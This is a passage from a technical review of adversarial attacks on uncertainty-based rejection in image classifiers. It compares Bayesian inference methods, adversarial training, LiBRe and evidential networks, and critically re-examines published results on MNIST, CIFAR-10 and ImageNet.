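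| Network | Score | No attack | Limit 0.0005, softmax target | Limit 0.0005, score target | Limit 0.005, softmax target | Limit 0.005, score target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy | 9.5 | 34.3 | 32.2 | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance | 12.0 | 37.1 | 32.2 | 62.4 | 45.3 |
| VGG16 | Entropy | 8.7 | 33.3 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
| VGG16 | Variance | 11.2 | 36.2 | 29.7 | 56.6 | 41.5 |

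Rejecting images at random would give an average error rate of about 28% for MobileNetV2 and 27% for VGG16, so rejecting by either score did worse than that even at the smaller limit. The worst possible order, which rejects every correctly classified image before any misclassified one, would give about 64% for MobileNetV2. The softmax attack came within two percentage points of that with either score.

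Attacking the softmax did more damage than attacking the score itself in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the softmax came from a single network with no posterior samples. The exception was entropy on VGG16 at the larger limit, and it reversed when Galil and El-Yaniv used 30 samples. The direct attack on variance was weaker every time, which fits the results of Ledda and colleagues. One change to the image disrupts both scores because lowering the confidence of a right answer moves the image towards the boundary, where the samples disagree, and raising the confidence of a wrong answer moves it away from the boundary, where they agree.

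The smaller limit, 0.0005, is about an eighth of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so an attacker could use it only by feeding numbers straight into the network. The larger limit is a little over one level. The attacker also needs the right label for each image, or another model that is good at guessing it. A black-box attack, which works without access to the network, raised the average error rate for MobileNetV2 with entropy to 27.5% at a limit of 0.05, about the same as random rejection.

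### Making the classifier reject good inputs

Some attackers gain from rejections. If a hospital sends uncertain scans to a doctor, an attacker can overload the staff by raising the uncertainty of every scan, without knowing the right labels or causing a wrong diagnosis.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose a whole predictive distribution. The attack then changes the input to bring the classifier's averaged prediction as close as possible to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a target distribution q over the classes, this is the same as minimising

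−Σ q(y) log p(y | x′, D)

where x′ is the altered input. If q puts all its weight on one wrong class, the formula becomes −log of that class's averaged probability, which is the objective of an ordinary targeted attack. If q is uniform, the attack pushes the prediction towards maximum entropy.

Arce and colleagues attacked a small Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST by variational inference. They raised the entropy of ordinary digits and lowered the entropy of images of letters, which the network should have rejected. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, but with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, either attack made entropy almost useless for telling digits from letters. On an equal mix of digits and letters, accuracy after rejection fell sharply at every threshold.

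Total uncertainty is generally easy to raise. If an attacker can change the predicted label within the limit, they can also force a rejection with an equal or smaller change, provided the threshold on total uncertainty is below 1 bit. The prediction changes continuously along a straight line from the original image to the attacked one, so at some point on that line the two most likely classes have the same averaged probability. No class can then have a probability above 0.5, so the entropy is at least 1 bit.

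*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) uses a related argument to suggest that training against label changes should also make entropy harder to raise.

The argument does not extend to epistemic uncertainty. If all the samples reach even odds at the same point, total uncertainty is 1 bit and epistemic uncertainty is zero. To raise epistemic uncertainty, the attacker has to make the samples disagree, and making them less confident may not be enough. Suppose two samples initially assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 to the correct class, and an attack lowers these to 0.90 and 0.80. Total uncertainty rises to 0.61 bits, so a test with a 0.5-bit threshold rejects the input. Epistemic uncertainty rises to only 0.014 bits, so a test with a 0.1-bit threshold accepts it.

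Total uncertainty is therefore always at least as easy to raise above a given number of bits as epistemic uncertainty. The comparison is less clear when both thresholds are set to accept the same fraction of inputs, because the epistemic threshold may be much lower. An epistemic threshold of 0.01 bits would also reject the input in this example.

Experiments show that attackers can raise epistemic uncertainty, but they don't show how hard this is by comparison. Galil and El-Yaniv raised it on correctly classified images by attacking the variance directly, but their error rates also include the effect of lowering the variance on misclassified images. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, tried to cause errors by pushing images towards regions where dropout networks disagree. Combining this with an ordinary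 attack raised the success rate from 82.59% to 85.40% on MNIST and from 88.06% to 90.03% on CIFAR-10.

Arce and colleagues' experiment with linear regression suggests that more training data makes this harder. They tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction without changing its mean. With a large training set, nearly all the variance was noise, which their model treats as the same for every input, so an attacker could change little of it. They therefore reduced the training set to ten points. Even then, a change of one standard deviation was not enough for an input in the middle of the data, and most of the successful changes moved inputs away from the training points.

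### Attacks on mutual information itself

None of the studies by Carlini and Wagner, Grosse and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv, or Arce and colleagues attacked mutual information. The first three measured epistemic uncertainty by variance, and Arce and colleagues measured only predictive entropy in their classification tests. Kopetzki and colleagues came closer by attacking uncertainty estimates, including differential entropy and mutual information, but their models do not use posterior samples. PGD+, the two-stage attack by Feng and colleagues, also targets uncertainty.

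Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues say that only their own earlier work had explored epistemic uncertainty in this setting. They overlook the variance experiments by Galil and El-Yaniv, but they are right that such tests are rare. They attribute this to how few of the networks trained to resist attacks are Bayesian.

The missing experiments matter little for attacks that try to avoid rejection, because low enough predictive entropy guarantees low mutual information. They matter more for attacks that try to force rejection, because high predictive entropy does not guarantee high mutual information. A classifier that rejects on mutual information might withstand those attacks better, but the reported experiments do not test this.

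## Does more accurate Bayesian inference help under attack?

More accurate Bayesian inference seems to help a classifier reject attacked inputs, but it does not stop attacks from causing errors. One group reported that a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) kept 97% accuracy under PGD, but Feng and colleagues corrected the attack and measured about 2%. In their benchmark, total uncertainty from HMC exposed attacks better than total uncertainty from methods that need less compute, though on one of two datasets it still did worse than random rejection. The benchmark did not test epistemic uncertainty, so it can't show whether epistemic uncertainty would be the better score with an accurate posterior.

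The hope that a better posterior would help comes from two earlier papers. Smith and Gal attributed dropout's weakness partly to its crude posterior, and Gal and Smith found that their attack on an HMC network did little better than random noise.

### Why the gradients might cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian networks to resist attack:

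1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold can't raise the loss, so an attacker can use only the part of the gradient that points off it.
2. The data do not constrain that part. For any network that fits, there is another with the same predictions on the manifold and the opposite gradient off it.
3. If the prior is flat, both networks get the same posterior weight. Their gradients cancel in the average, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

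For the last step to hold, an opposite network must exist and the posterior must give equal weight to all the networks on each side. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore call the earlier result a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. Such a network behaves as a Gaussian process. Its average output is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training points, and moving the input a tiny distance at right angles to the subspace leaves those similarities unchanged.

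The gradients cancel only in the average over posterior samples. Suppose two samples from a two-class classifier's posterior give the right class log-odds of 4 + 10t and 4 − 10t, where t is the distance from the manifold. At t = 0, both give it a probability of 0.98, and their gradients cancel. At t = 0.8, one gives it nearly 1 and the other 0.02. The average is 0.51, so the answer is still right, but epistemic uncertainty is 0.93 bits and total uncertainty is 1 bit. A posterior with this symmetry would resist the attack, and either measure of uncertainty could trigger rejection.

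Real classifiers use a finite number of samples, which won't form exact pairs, so some gradient remains. Averaging more samples shrinks it but doesn't eliminate it, and FGSM and PGD use only its sign. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still produce an effective attack. The theorem also covers only points on the manifold, while PGD often starts from a random point nearby.

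Bortolussi and colleagues did find the predicted effect in a small regression problem whose inputs lie on a line in a plane. With 16 hidden units, the average gradient at right angles to the line was 0.056 for HMC and 0.434 for ordinary training. With 512 units, the figures were 0.013 and 0.123.

### Random noise did more damage than the attacks

Carbone and colleagues then attacked networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using 500 test images, 250 posterior samples and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives accuracy in percent.

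| Images | Inference | Random change | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, the random change did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished as predicted. It also shows that PGD missed errors, so the 97% can't be the network's true accuracy under attack. If random changes within the limit cause errors on 15% of the digits, an attacker can fool the network on at least 15% of them by trying random changes.

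The 2022 paper reports less extreme figures for the same limit on MNIST. With ordinary training, 33% of the images withstood PGD, compared with 51% with variational inference and 86% with HMC. Bortolussi and colleagues also used ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network, and found it less effective against Bayesian networks than ordinary ones. ZOO is a useful check on gradient attacks, but it also depends on the output changing when the input changes slightly. If a probability has rounded to exactly 1, small changes to the input may leave it at 1.

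### What the corrected attack found

Feng and colleagues found three faults in the published code. The code applied softmax twice, as in the cats-and-dogs experiment. It used the weaker form of attack, which averages the gradients of the individual networks. The networks' raw scores were also so large that many gradients became exactly zero.

The last fault can look just like the cancellation in the theorem. Suppose the right class scores 110 higher than its only rival. The rival's probability is then about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the computer stores it as zero and the gradient disappears. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while constructing the attack. In this example, that would reduce the lead to 1.1 and the right class's probability to 0.75, which gives a usable gradient. They then tested the altered images on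 the original network.

| Inference | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because Feng and colleagues give a limit of 0.3 for their test, three times the original, and some of the drop must come from that. FashionMNIST gives a better comparison because both groups used a limit of 0.1 there. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.7%. The networks had different designs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points.

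Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they argue that it doesn't explain the reported robustness, which came from faulty attacks on finite networks.

Other evidence of robustness was also weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reported a large gain in robustness, but the attacks were generated on an ordinary network and might not transfer to a Bayesian one. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) had already noted that attackers could defeat Bayesian networks by using several posterior samples to estimate the gradient.

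### Four inference methods in one benchmark

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, dropout, standard variational inference and function-space variational inference. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. They ran HMC only on the first two datasets because it requires too much computation for the larger network they used on CIFAR-10.

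Accurate inference did not prevent misclassification. Under PGD attack, the HMC network classified 0.6% of MNIST digits and 6.7% of FashionMNIST images correctly, compared with 1.1% and 8.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. At smaller perturbation limits, accuracy depended heavily on training settings, and Feng and colleagues again found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks.

A classifier that gets nearly every attacked image wrong can still be useful if it rejects those images. This was tested on an equal mix of clean and attacked images by rejecting the ones with the highest total uncertainty and measuring accuracy on the rest. Average selective accuracy (ASA) is that accuracy averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

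If the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, random rejection gives an ASA of 50%. Accuracy rises to 100% by a rejection rate of 50% with a perfect score, and falls to zero with the worst possible one. The rise and fall are curved because rejection also reduces the number of answers. For example, when a perfect score is used to reject a quarter of the images, accuracy is 50/75, or 67%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. The best and worst possible ASA are therefore about 84.7% and 15.3%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats the rise and fall as straight lines.

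Feng and colleagues' strongest attack, PGD+, first takes 40 PGD steps to make the averaged prediction wrong. It then takes another 40 steps from the resulting image to lower total uncertainty, while staying within the allowed distance from the original image. The aim is a wrong answer with lower uncertainty than clean images have. The attacker doesn't need the true label, because the first stage uses the classifier's prediction for the clean image instead. They found PGD+ stronger than 80 steps against accuracy alone or against a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

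The table gives the ASA in percent.

| Images | Inference | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space variational | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
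| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The FGSM figures are high partly because the classifier still gets some of those images right. That hardly affects the PGD figures on MNIST, where almost every attacked image is misclassified. With the three methods that need less computation, PGD made the classifier more certain about attacked images than clean ones, although it does not target uncertainty.

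HMC is the exception. On MNIST, its ASA stayed above 50% even under PGD+, so attacked digits tended to have higher total uncertainty than clean ones. On FashionMNIST, its ASA fell below 50%, so rejecting at random would have been better, although HMC was still 12 points ahead of the next method.

### Is HMC's lead due to better inference?

The evidence that more accurate inference helps comes mostly from the gap between HMC and the other three methods. If accuracy of inference explained the results, those three should also rank by how accurate their inference is. Under PGD on MNIST they roughly do, with function-space variational inference ahead of standard variational inference and dropout last. Under PGD+ the order reverses, and dropout, the crudest method, comes second to HMC. On CIFAR-10 all three are within half a point of each other under PGD+.

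HMC was also the least confident method on clean MNIST images. Averaged over rejection rates, its log loss there was 0.20, compared with 0.02 or less for the other methods with the same network design. Under PGD+ its log loss was 4.5, while theirs was 10.0 to 10.8, so its wrong answers were much less confident. Its lower confidence in both cases could come from a better posterior, but it could also come from training on less data.

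Feng and colleagues say they trained the HMC network on 10,000 MNIST images, a sixth of the usual training set, to save memory. With less data, posterior samples should disagree more, whatever the method. But it isn't clear that the benchmark's HMC network was trained this way, because Feng and colleagues report an accuracy of around 96%, while the benchmark lists 99.3% for HMC on clean digits. In a fair test, every method would be trained on the same images.

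The HMC samples also may not have been close to the true posterior. The network had about 100,000 parameters, which is small for an image classifier. The run discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps per sample, or about 4,000 steps in all. Izmailov and colleagues needed tens of thousands of passes through the data for a single sample, though from a larger network. A longer run might do better under attack, or it might remove an advantage that came from incomplete training. Feng and colleagues leave open how robust larger HMC networks are.

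### Hiding unfamiliar images

The benchmark also tested whether an attacker could get unfamiliar images accepted. Half of the test images came from the classifier's own dataset and half from another, such as FashionMNIST pictures for a digit classifier or photographs of house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Any answer on an unfamiliar image counted as wrong. The attack changed only the unfamiliar images, using PGD to lower their total uncertainty.

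Without an attack, every method did well, with an ASA between 75% and 84%. Under attack, HMC fell from 84% to 47% on MNIST and from 78% to 45% on FashionMNIST. The other methods fell to between 15% and 21% across the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored about 15.3%, the lowest value possible, which means the classifier rejected almost all of the familiar photographs before any of the house numbers.

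Good performance without an attack did not predict resistance to one. Function-space variational inference had the highest ASA on unattacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and the lowest on attacked ones. HMC's score again fell less than those of the other methods, but it was worse than random on both datasets.

### The missing test of epistemic uncertainty

All of these results use total uncertainty, because Feng and colleagues had seen no advantage in epistemic uncertainty on the cats-and-dogs network. The benchmark therefore tests whether better posteriors help, but not whether they help epistemic uncertainty in particular.

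The total scores do not show how the same images would rank by epistemic uncertainty. An attacked image can have less total uncertainty than a clean one but more epistemic uncertainty, and HMC samples may disagree enough for this to be common. PGD+ did not target mutual information directly, so an attack that did could probably lower it further.

More recent work comes close to this comparison. Arce and colleagues treated the members of a deep ensemble as posterior samples and attacked their expected entropy, but did not test mutual information. Lowering expected entropy does not necessarily lower mutual information, because two members can each put nearly all their probability on a different class. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses PGD+ against networks trained by variational inference and reports accuracy and log-likelihood. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*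 (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) studies rejection under attack, but compares adversarial training methods rather than inference methods.

An experiment that settled the question would need to separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of the score:

- **Networks.** Train the same network on the same images with dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble and a long HMC run, and check that the HMC samples have converged.
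- **Scores.** Compute predictive entropy and mutual information from the same samples, and set each threshold to accept the same share of clean images.
- **Attacks.** Attack accuracy alone, accuracy and entropy, and accuracy and mutual information. Require the final answer to be wrong in every case, since an attack that lowers uncertainty can drift back to the right class.
- **Limits.** Include changes too small to make the classifier fully confident in a wrong class, because an attack that achieves full confidence defeats both scores.

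The comparison should then test each score against all three attacks and use its worst result. If mutual information detected an attack on entropy but missed an attack on mutual information, the attacker would switch to the second attack. Epistemic uncertainty would have an advantage only if its worst result were better than that of total uncertainty. If it had this advantage with HMC but not with dropout, its defenders would be right to attribute the difference to dropout's approximation of the posterior.

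## What improves rejection under attack?

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, is the best-supported way to improve rejection under attack. It helps partly because the classifier makes fewer errors that need to be rejected. The main studies of adversarial training use total uncertainty and don't compare that score with an epistemic one. The best detection results for an epistemic score come from LiBRe, a network trained to give noisy images high uncertainty, but those results fell sharply when the attack was also designed to lower the score.

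### Why strong detection claims are suspect

Researchers often assume that detecting attacked inputs is much easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Call a detector robust on an image at limit ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered copy within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at limit ε/2:

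1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image within ε/2 of the input that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The original is then within the search range, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector correctly labels every image it accepts. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

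This classifier is impractical because finding an accepted image near a rejected one is a hard optimisation problem for a neural network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robustness more than computation does. A strong detection claim therefore implies a surprising claim about classification. For example, a detector with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, when the best known classifier reached about 79%.

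Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers with accuracy well above the best at the time. One of these, a detector that Feinman and colleagues based partly on dropout variance, implied an accuracy of at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Another implied 75%, compared with 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignore the detector.

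The proof doesn't depend on how the detector decides what to reject, so it applies to thresholds on both predictive entropy and mutual information. One score could still reject more attacked images than the other, as long as neither exceeds the theorem's limit on protection.

A second theorem, the converse of the first, shows that if a classifier is robust at ε/2, a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled image within ε/2 is robust at ε. This detector also needs a computationally intensive search, and it rejects some clean images. Still, the theorem means that progress in robust classification is also progress in rejection.

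### More accurate, but worse at ranking errors

Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst altered copy of each training image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each training step, PGD attacks the current batch of images, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked copies. TRADES, a common variant, trains on the clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy.

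This could help rejection by reducing the classifier's errors and by limiting how far an attack can push its predictions, which should make the remaining errors less confident. Sournac and colleagues tested whether those errors are less confident. They trained networks with several published methods under the same conditions and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

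The table shows results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. "Accepted errors" is the percentage of all inputs that the classifier answers and gets wrong, averaged over coverage levels. It therefore depends on both the number of errors and how they rank by uncertainty.

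| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Accepted errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 12.3 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 12.8 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 11.3 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.970 | 10.7 |

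Weight perturbation trains the network against small harmful changes to its weights as well as to the images. IKL-AT resembles TRADES but uses another measure of the difference between predictions. Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT.

IKL-AT classified 4.6 percentage points more attacked images correctly than standard adversarial training, but it was worse at ranking its errors for rejection. If it had ranked them as well as standard adversarial training did, its accepted errors would have been about 10.2 instead of 11.3. Averaged over four kinds of data augmentation and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.1% to 69.9%, but its selective prediction was slightly worse, with accepted errors rising from 7.85 to 8.00.

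The high AUROCs under attack are misleading. AutoAttack normally leaves an image unaltered if it can't fool the classifier, so the correct predictions in this test are mostly on clean images and the wrong ones on altered images. PGD alters every image, and the figures Sournac and colleagues give for 100 steps of it imply an AUROC of only about 0.75 for IKL-AT, compared with about 0.90 for the same networks under AutoAttack. None of these attacks was designed to lower uncertainty, so an attacker who knew the rejection rule could probably do more damage.

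### Training on evidence for each class

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, uses a single Dirichlet-based network like those that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked. Training and rejection work as follows:

1. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the values α₁ to α_C, whose sum is S. The predicted probability of class c is α_c / S.
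2. A loss on the clean image, L_clean, rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others.
3. PGD searches within the limit for the altered copy whose values log α′ differ most from log α. A variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures the difference.
4. The optimiser adjusts the network to minimise L_clean + β · D(log α, log α′), where β sets the weight of the second term.
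5. In use, the classifier rejects an input if the entropy of its predicted probabilities is above a threshold.

The fourth step trains the network to keep both its probabilities and its total evidence stable under attack. If no value of log α changes by more than 0.1, S changes by at most 11% and each probability by at most 22%. Training does not guarantee that the changes in log α stay within such a limit.

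The same network also provides an epistemic score, because S is low when there is little evidence. With two classes, α values of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict even odds, so total uncertainty is 1 bit in each case. But S rises from 2 in the first case to 100 in the second, and mutual information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.007 bits. The classifier could reject on either score without extra computation.

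Sournac and colleagues do not directly compare total and epistemic uncertainty. They describe entropy as the rejection score, but their supplement suggests that the main results for EV-AT used a different score. When they rescored every method by entropy, the other methods' results on clean images did not change, while EV-AT's accepted errors rose from 2.64 to 2.85 with one kind of augmentation and from 2.78 to 3.00 with another. If the original score was based on S, an epistemic score did slightly better than total uncertainty on clean images.

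When every method used entropy as its score, EV-AT led only slightly under 100 steps of PGD. Its accepted errors were 13.1 against 13.4 for the next-best method with one kind of augmentation, and 13.2 against 13.3 with the other. On CIFAR-100, IKL-AT had fewer accepted errors than EV-AT under AutoAttack with three of the four kinds of augmentation.

In other tests, replacing the evidence-based loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised accepted errors from 6.67 to 7.88, averaged over clean and attacked images. Training with an ordinary attack instead of one on the evidence lowered them to 6.38. The benefit therefore seems to come from how the network learns from clean images, and training against an attack on the evidence adds nothing. The penalty on differences between clean and attacked outputs is still essential, because without it accuracy under attack fell to 1%.

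Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) report in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* that attacks easily lead evidence-based models to make overconfident errors. Their remedy needs no retraining. It transforms an input in several ways that should preserve its label, then adjusts the uncertainty according to how much the model's outputs for the transformed copies conflict. The method measures disagreement between versions of the input, rather than between networks as mutual information does. An attacker who knew the transformations could try to fool the model on all the copies at once, much as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout patterns.

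### Robust networks under uncertainty attacks

Adversarial training also limits how far an attacker who ignores the label can move total uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues used 150 steps of PGD on 23 adversarially trained networks to maximize the entropy of each prediction, then to minimize it. The gap between the two results is the range over which an attacker can move the entropy.

On CIFAR-10, excluding one network whose gradients were too uninformative for a reliable attack, this range averaged between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30. On ImageNet, it was between 1.35 and 2.27 nats out of 6.91. Robust accuracy was only loosely related to the size of the range. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest range classified 64% of attacked images correctly, and the one with the smallest range classified 52% correctly.

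Ledda and colleagues also derive an explanation for this resistance from a simplified two-class problem. If the true probability of a class is z and an attack can shift the prediction by β, adversarial training leads to a prediction of z − β(2z − 1). With z at 0.9 and β at 0.1, the prediction is 0.82, so entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. They argue that an attacker starting from higher entropy must reduce it further to reach a given level. But if entropy is higher on all clean images, engineers will set a higher rejection threshold to keep the same coverage, which may cancel much of the added difficulty for the attacker.

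Their test with unfamiliar images avoids this problem because it depends only on ranking. The test used six robust networks to separate 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from 800 photographs of new classes. Without an attack, entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. After PGD lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth. The five therefore still ranked unfamiliar images better than chance, unlike the ordinary networks in the earlier attack studies.

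Because robust Bayesian models are scarce, all 23 models are single networks without posterior samples, so they have no mutual information to attack. Ledda and colleagues propose testing adversarially trained Bayesian networks next.

### A network trained to disagree about noise

The strongest case for an epistemic score comes from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*. They start with a trained network, make 20 copies of its last block of layers, and train the copies further as posterior samples. All the copies share the earlier layers. The score is the variance of the internal features that the copies compute for an image:

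U(x) = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ‖z_t − z̄‖²

Here z_t is the list of features from copy t, z̄ is the average over the copies, and T is the number of copies.

Ordinary training does not specifically encourage the copies to disagree about attacked images. Deng and colleagues therefore add random noise to the training images and reward differences between the copies' features on these noisy images, up to a cap. Training needs no attacked images, so the method is not tied to a particular attack.

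On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the AUROC for detecting attacks was at least 0.98 against all ten attacks, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 76%. Detection was also almost perfect in face recognition, and the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for a system that locates objects in photographs.

The table gives the AUROC for four of the ImageNet attacks. DIM is a variant of BIM that randomly transforms the image at each step.

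| Attack | Dropout, feature variance | LiBRe, feature variance | LiBRe, softmax variance | LiBRe, feature variance, attack also lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.708 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.361 | 0.221 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.107 | 0.036 |
| DIM | 0.628 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 1.000 |

Softmax variance, the usual epistemic score that Smith and Gal related to mutual information, did much worse than feature variance with the same 20 copies, and worse than chance against PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the softmax discarding information that does not affect the class. LiBRe's success therefore depends on internal features and is weak evidence for mutual information. Deng and colleagues did not test entropy, so their results also don't show that an epistemic score was better than a total one.

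The noise training also accounts for much of the improvement. Adding it to a standard variational network raised the AUROC against FGSM from 0.102 to 0.986. The networks may have learned to react to any change to the pixels. The ordinary images in these tests had no added noise, unlike those in Smith and Gal's experiment, so it is unclear how many harmless but noisy photographs LiBRe would reject.

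The last column of the table comes from a test in the paper's appendix, where the attacker also tries to lower the feature variance. For seven of the ten attacks, the AUROC fell to between 0.04 and 0.25, far below chance. The three exceptions were DIM and two versions of the one-step FGSM. Deng and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access would probably defeat LiBRe, but argue that it works well if the attacker doesn't know about it. They don't say how often the modified attacks still caused a wrong answer.

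The link between detection and classification is a reason to expect this failure. LiBRe's lowest AUROC against an attack with a per-pixel limit was 0.984. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, some threshold would give false-alarm and missed-attack rates of about 6.5% each. Subtracting both from the clean accuracy of 76% leaves about 63% at a limit of 16/255. If that held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 63% accuracy at half that limit, 8/255. The best ImageNet network in the study by Ledda and colleagues, published years later, reaches 60% at only 4/255.

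### Adversarial training for Bayesian networks

Deng and colleagues suggest adversarial training to help LiBRe withstand such attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, had already combined it with variational inference. Their method alternates between attacking the training images with PGD and updating the weight distributions on the attacked copies. They reported better robustness than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets. However, *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) argues that a fair attack must account for the random weights, and that there is no strong evidence of an advantage over ordinary networks under such an attack.

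*Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense* (Doan et al., 2022) develops the idea by training the network to gain a similar amount of information from an image and its attacked copy. This may improve accuracy, but it could make attacks harder to detect. If mutual information measures that gain, successful training makes epistemic uncertainty similar on clean and attacked images, so a detector can no longer use it to tell them apart.

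A more basic objection is that adversarial training is no longer Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule weights each parameter setting by the probability that setting gives to the observed labels. Adversarial training instead uses the lowest probability the setting gives to the right label on any altered copy of the image within the limit. Suppose one setting gives "cat" a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 across these copies, and "dog" the rest. The lowest probabilities are 0.4 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". These add up to 0.7 rather than 1, so they are not a probability distribution over the labels, and multiplying them by a prior does not give an ordinary posterior.

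LiBRe has the same problem in a milder form, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their noise training moves the result slightly away from the true posterior. One could reply that an ordinary network's true posterior is not worth preserving, because its prior doesn't reflect the fact that small changes to an image don't change what it shows. Adversarial training adds this information, though crudely.

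The objection matters more for the choice of score than for accuracy. Mutual information equals the expected regret under log loss only if the samples represent what the learner should believe about the parameters. After adversarial training, it only measures how much the sampled networks disagree, which partly reflects how the training was set up. It might still rank errors well, but that would need to be tested experimentally. The benchmark by Sournac and colleagues does not test it, because it compares single networks without posterior samples. Work on adversarially trained Bayesian networks has focused on accuracy under attack, which does not depend on the rejection score.
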